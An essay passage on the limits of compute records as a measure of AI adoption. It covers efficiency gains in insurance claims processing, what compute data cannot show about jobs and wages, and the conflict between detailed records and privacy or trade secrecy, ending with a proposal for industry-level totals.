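Suppose insurers use the same amount of compute in two consecutive years, but better software cuts the operations needed for each claim by three-quarters. AI then handles four times as many claims, but the compute record shows no change. Statisticians would therefore need regular estimates of how many operations common tasks take.

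Even an accurate N wouldn't show whether claims handlers lost their jobs or moved to other work, whether wages fell, or who received the savings. Payroll data and employer surveys are better for that, and the US Census Bureau already asks firms about their use of AI. Compute records would be least useful for tracking political and cultural change, since a minister could let a chatbot make every important decision while using hardly any compute.

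Measuring AI's spread in this detail conflicts with protecting privacy. Sastry and colleagues hope that new technology will let regulators learn only whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps through a single yes-or-no signal. That would protect companies and their customers, but it wouldn't show a labour ministry which industries were automating. Detailed records could reveal trade secrets or let a government watch how a newspaper or a union used AI.

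If a security agency gathers compute records to catch dangerous training runs and keeps them secret, economists will learn nothing from them about work or wages. A statistics agency could resolve much of this conflict by collecting totals for whole industries, under a law that bans officials from using the data against individual firms.
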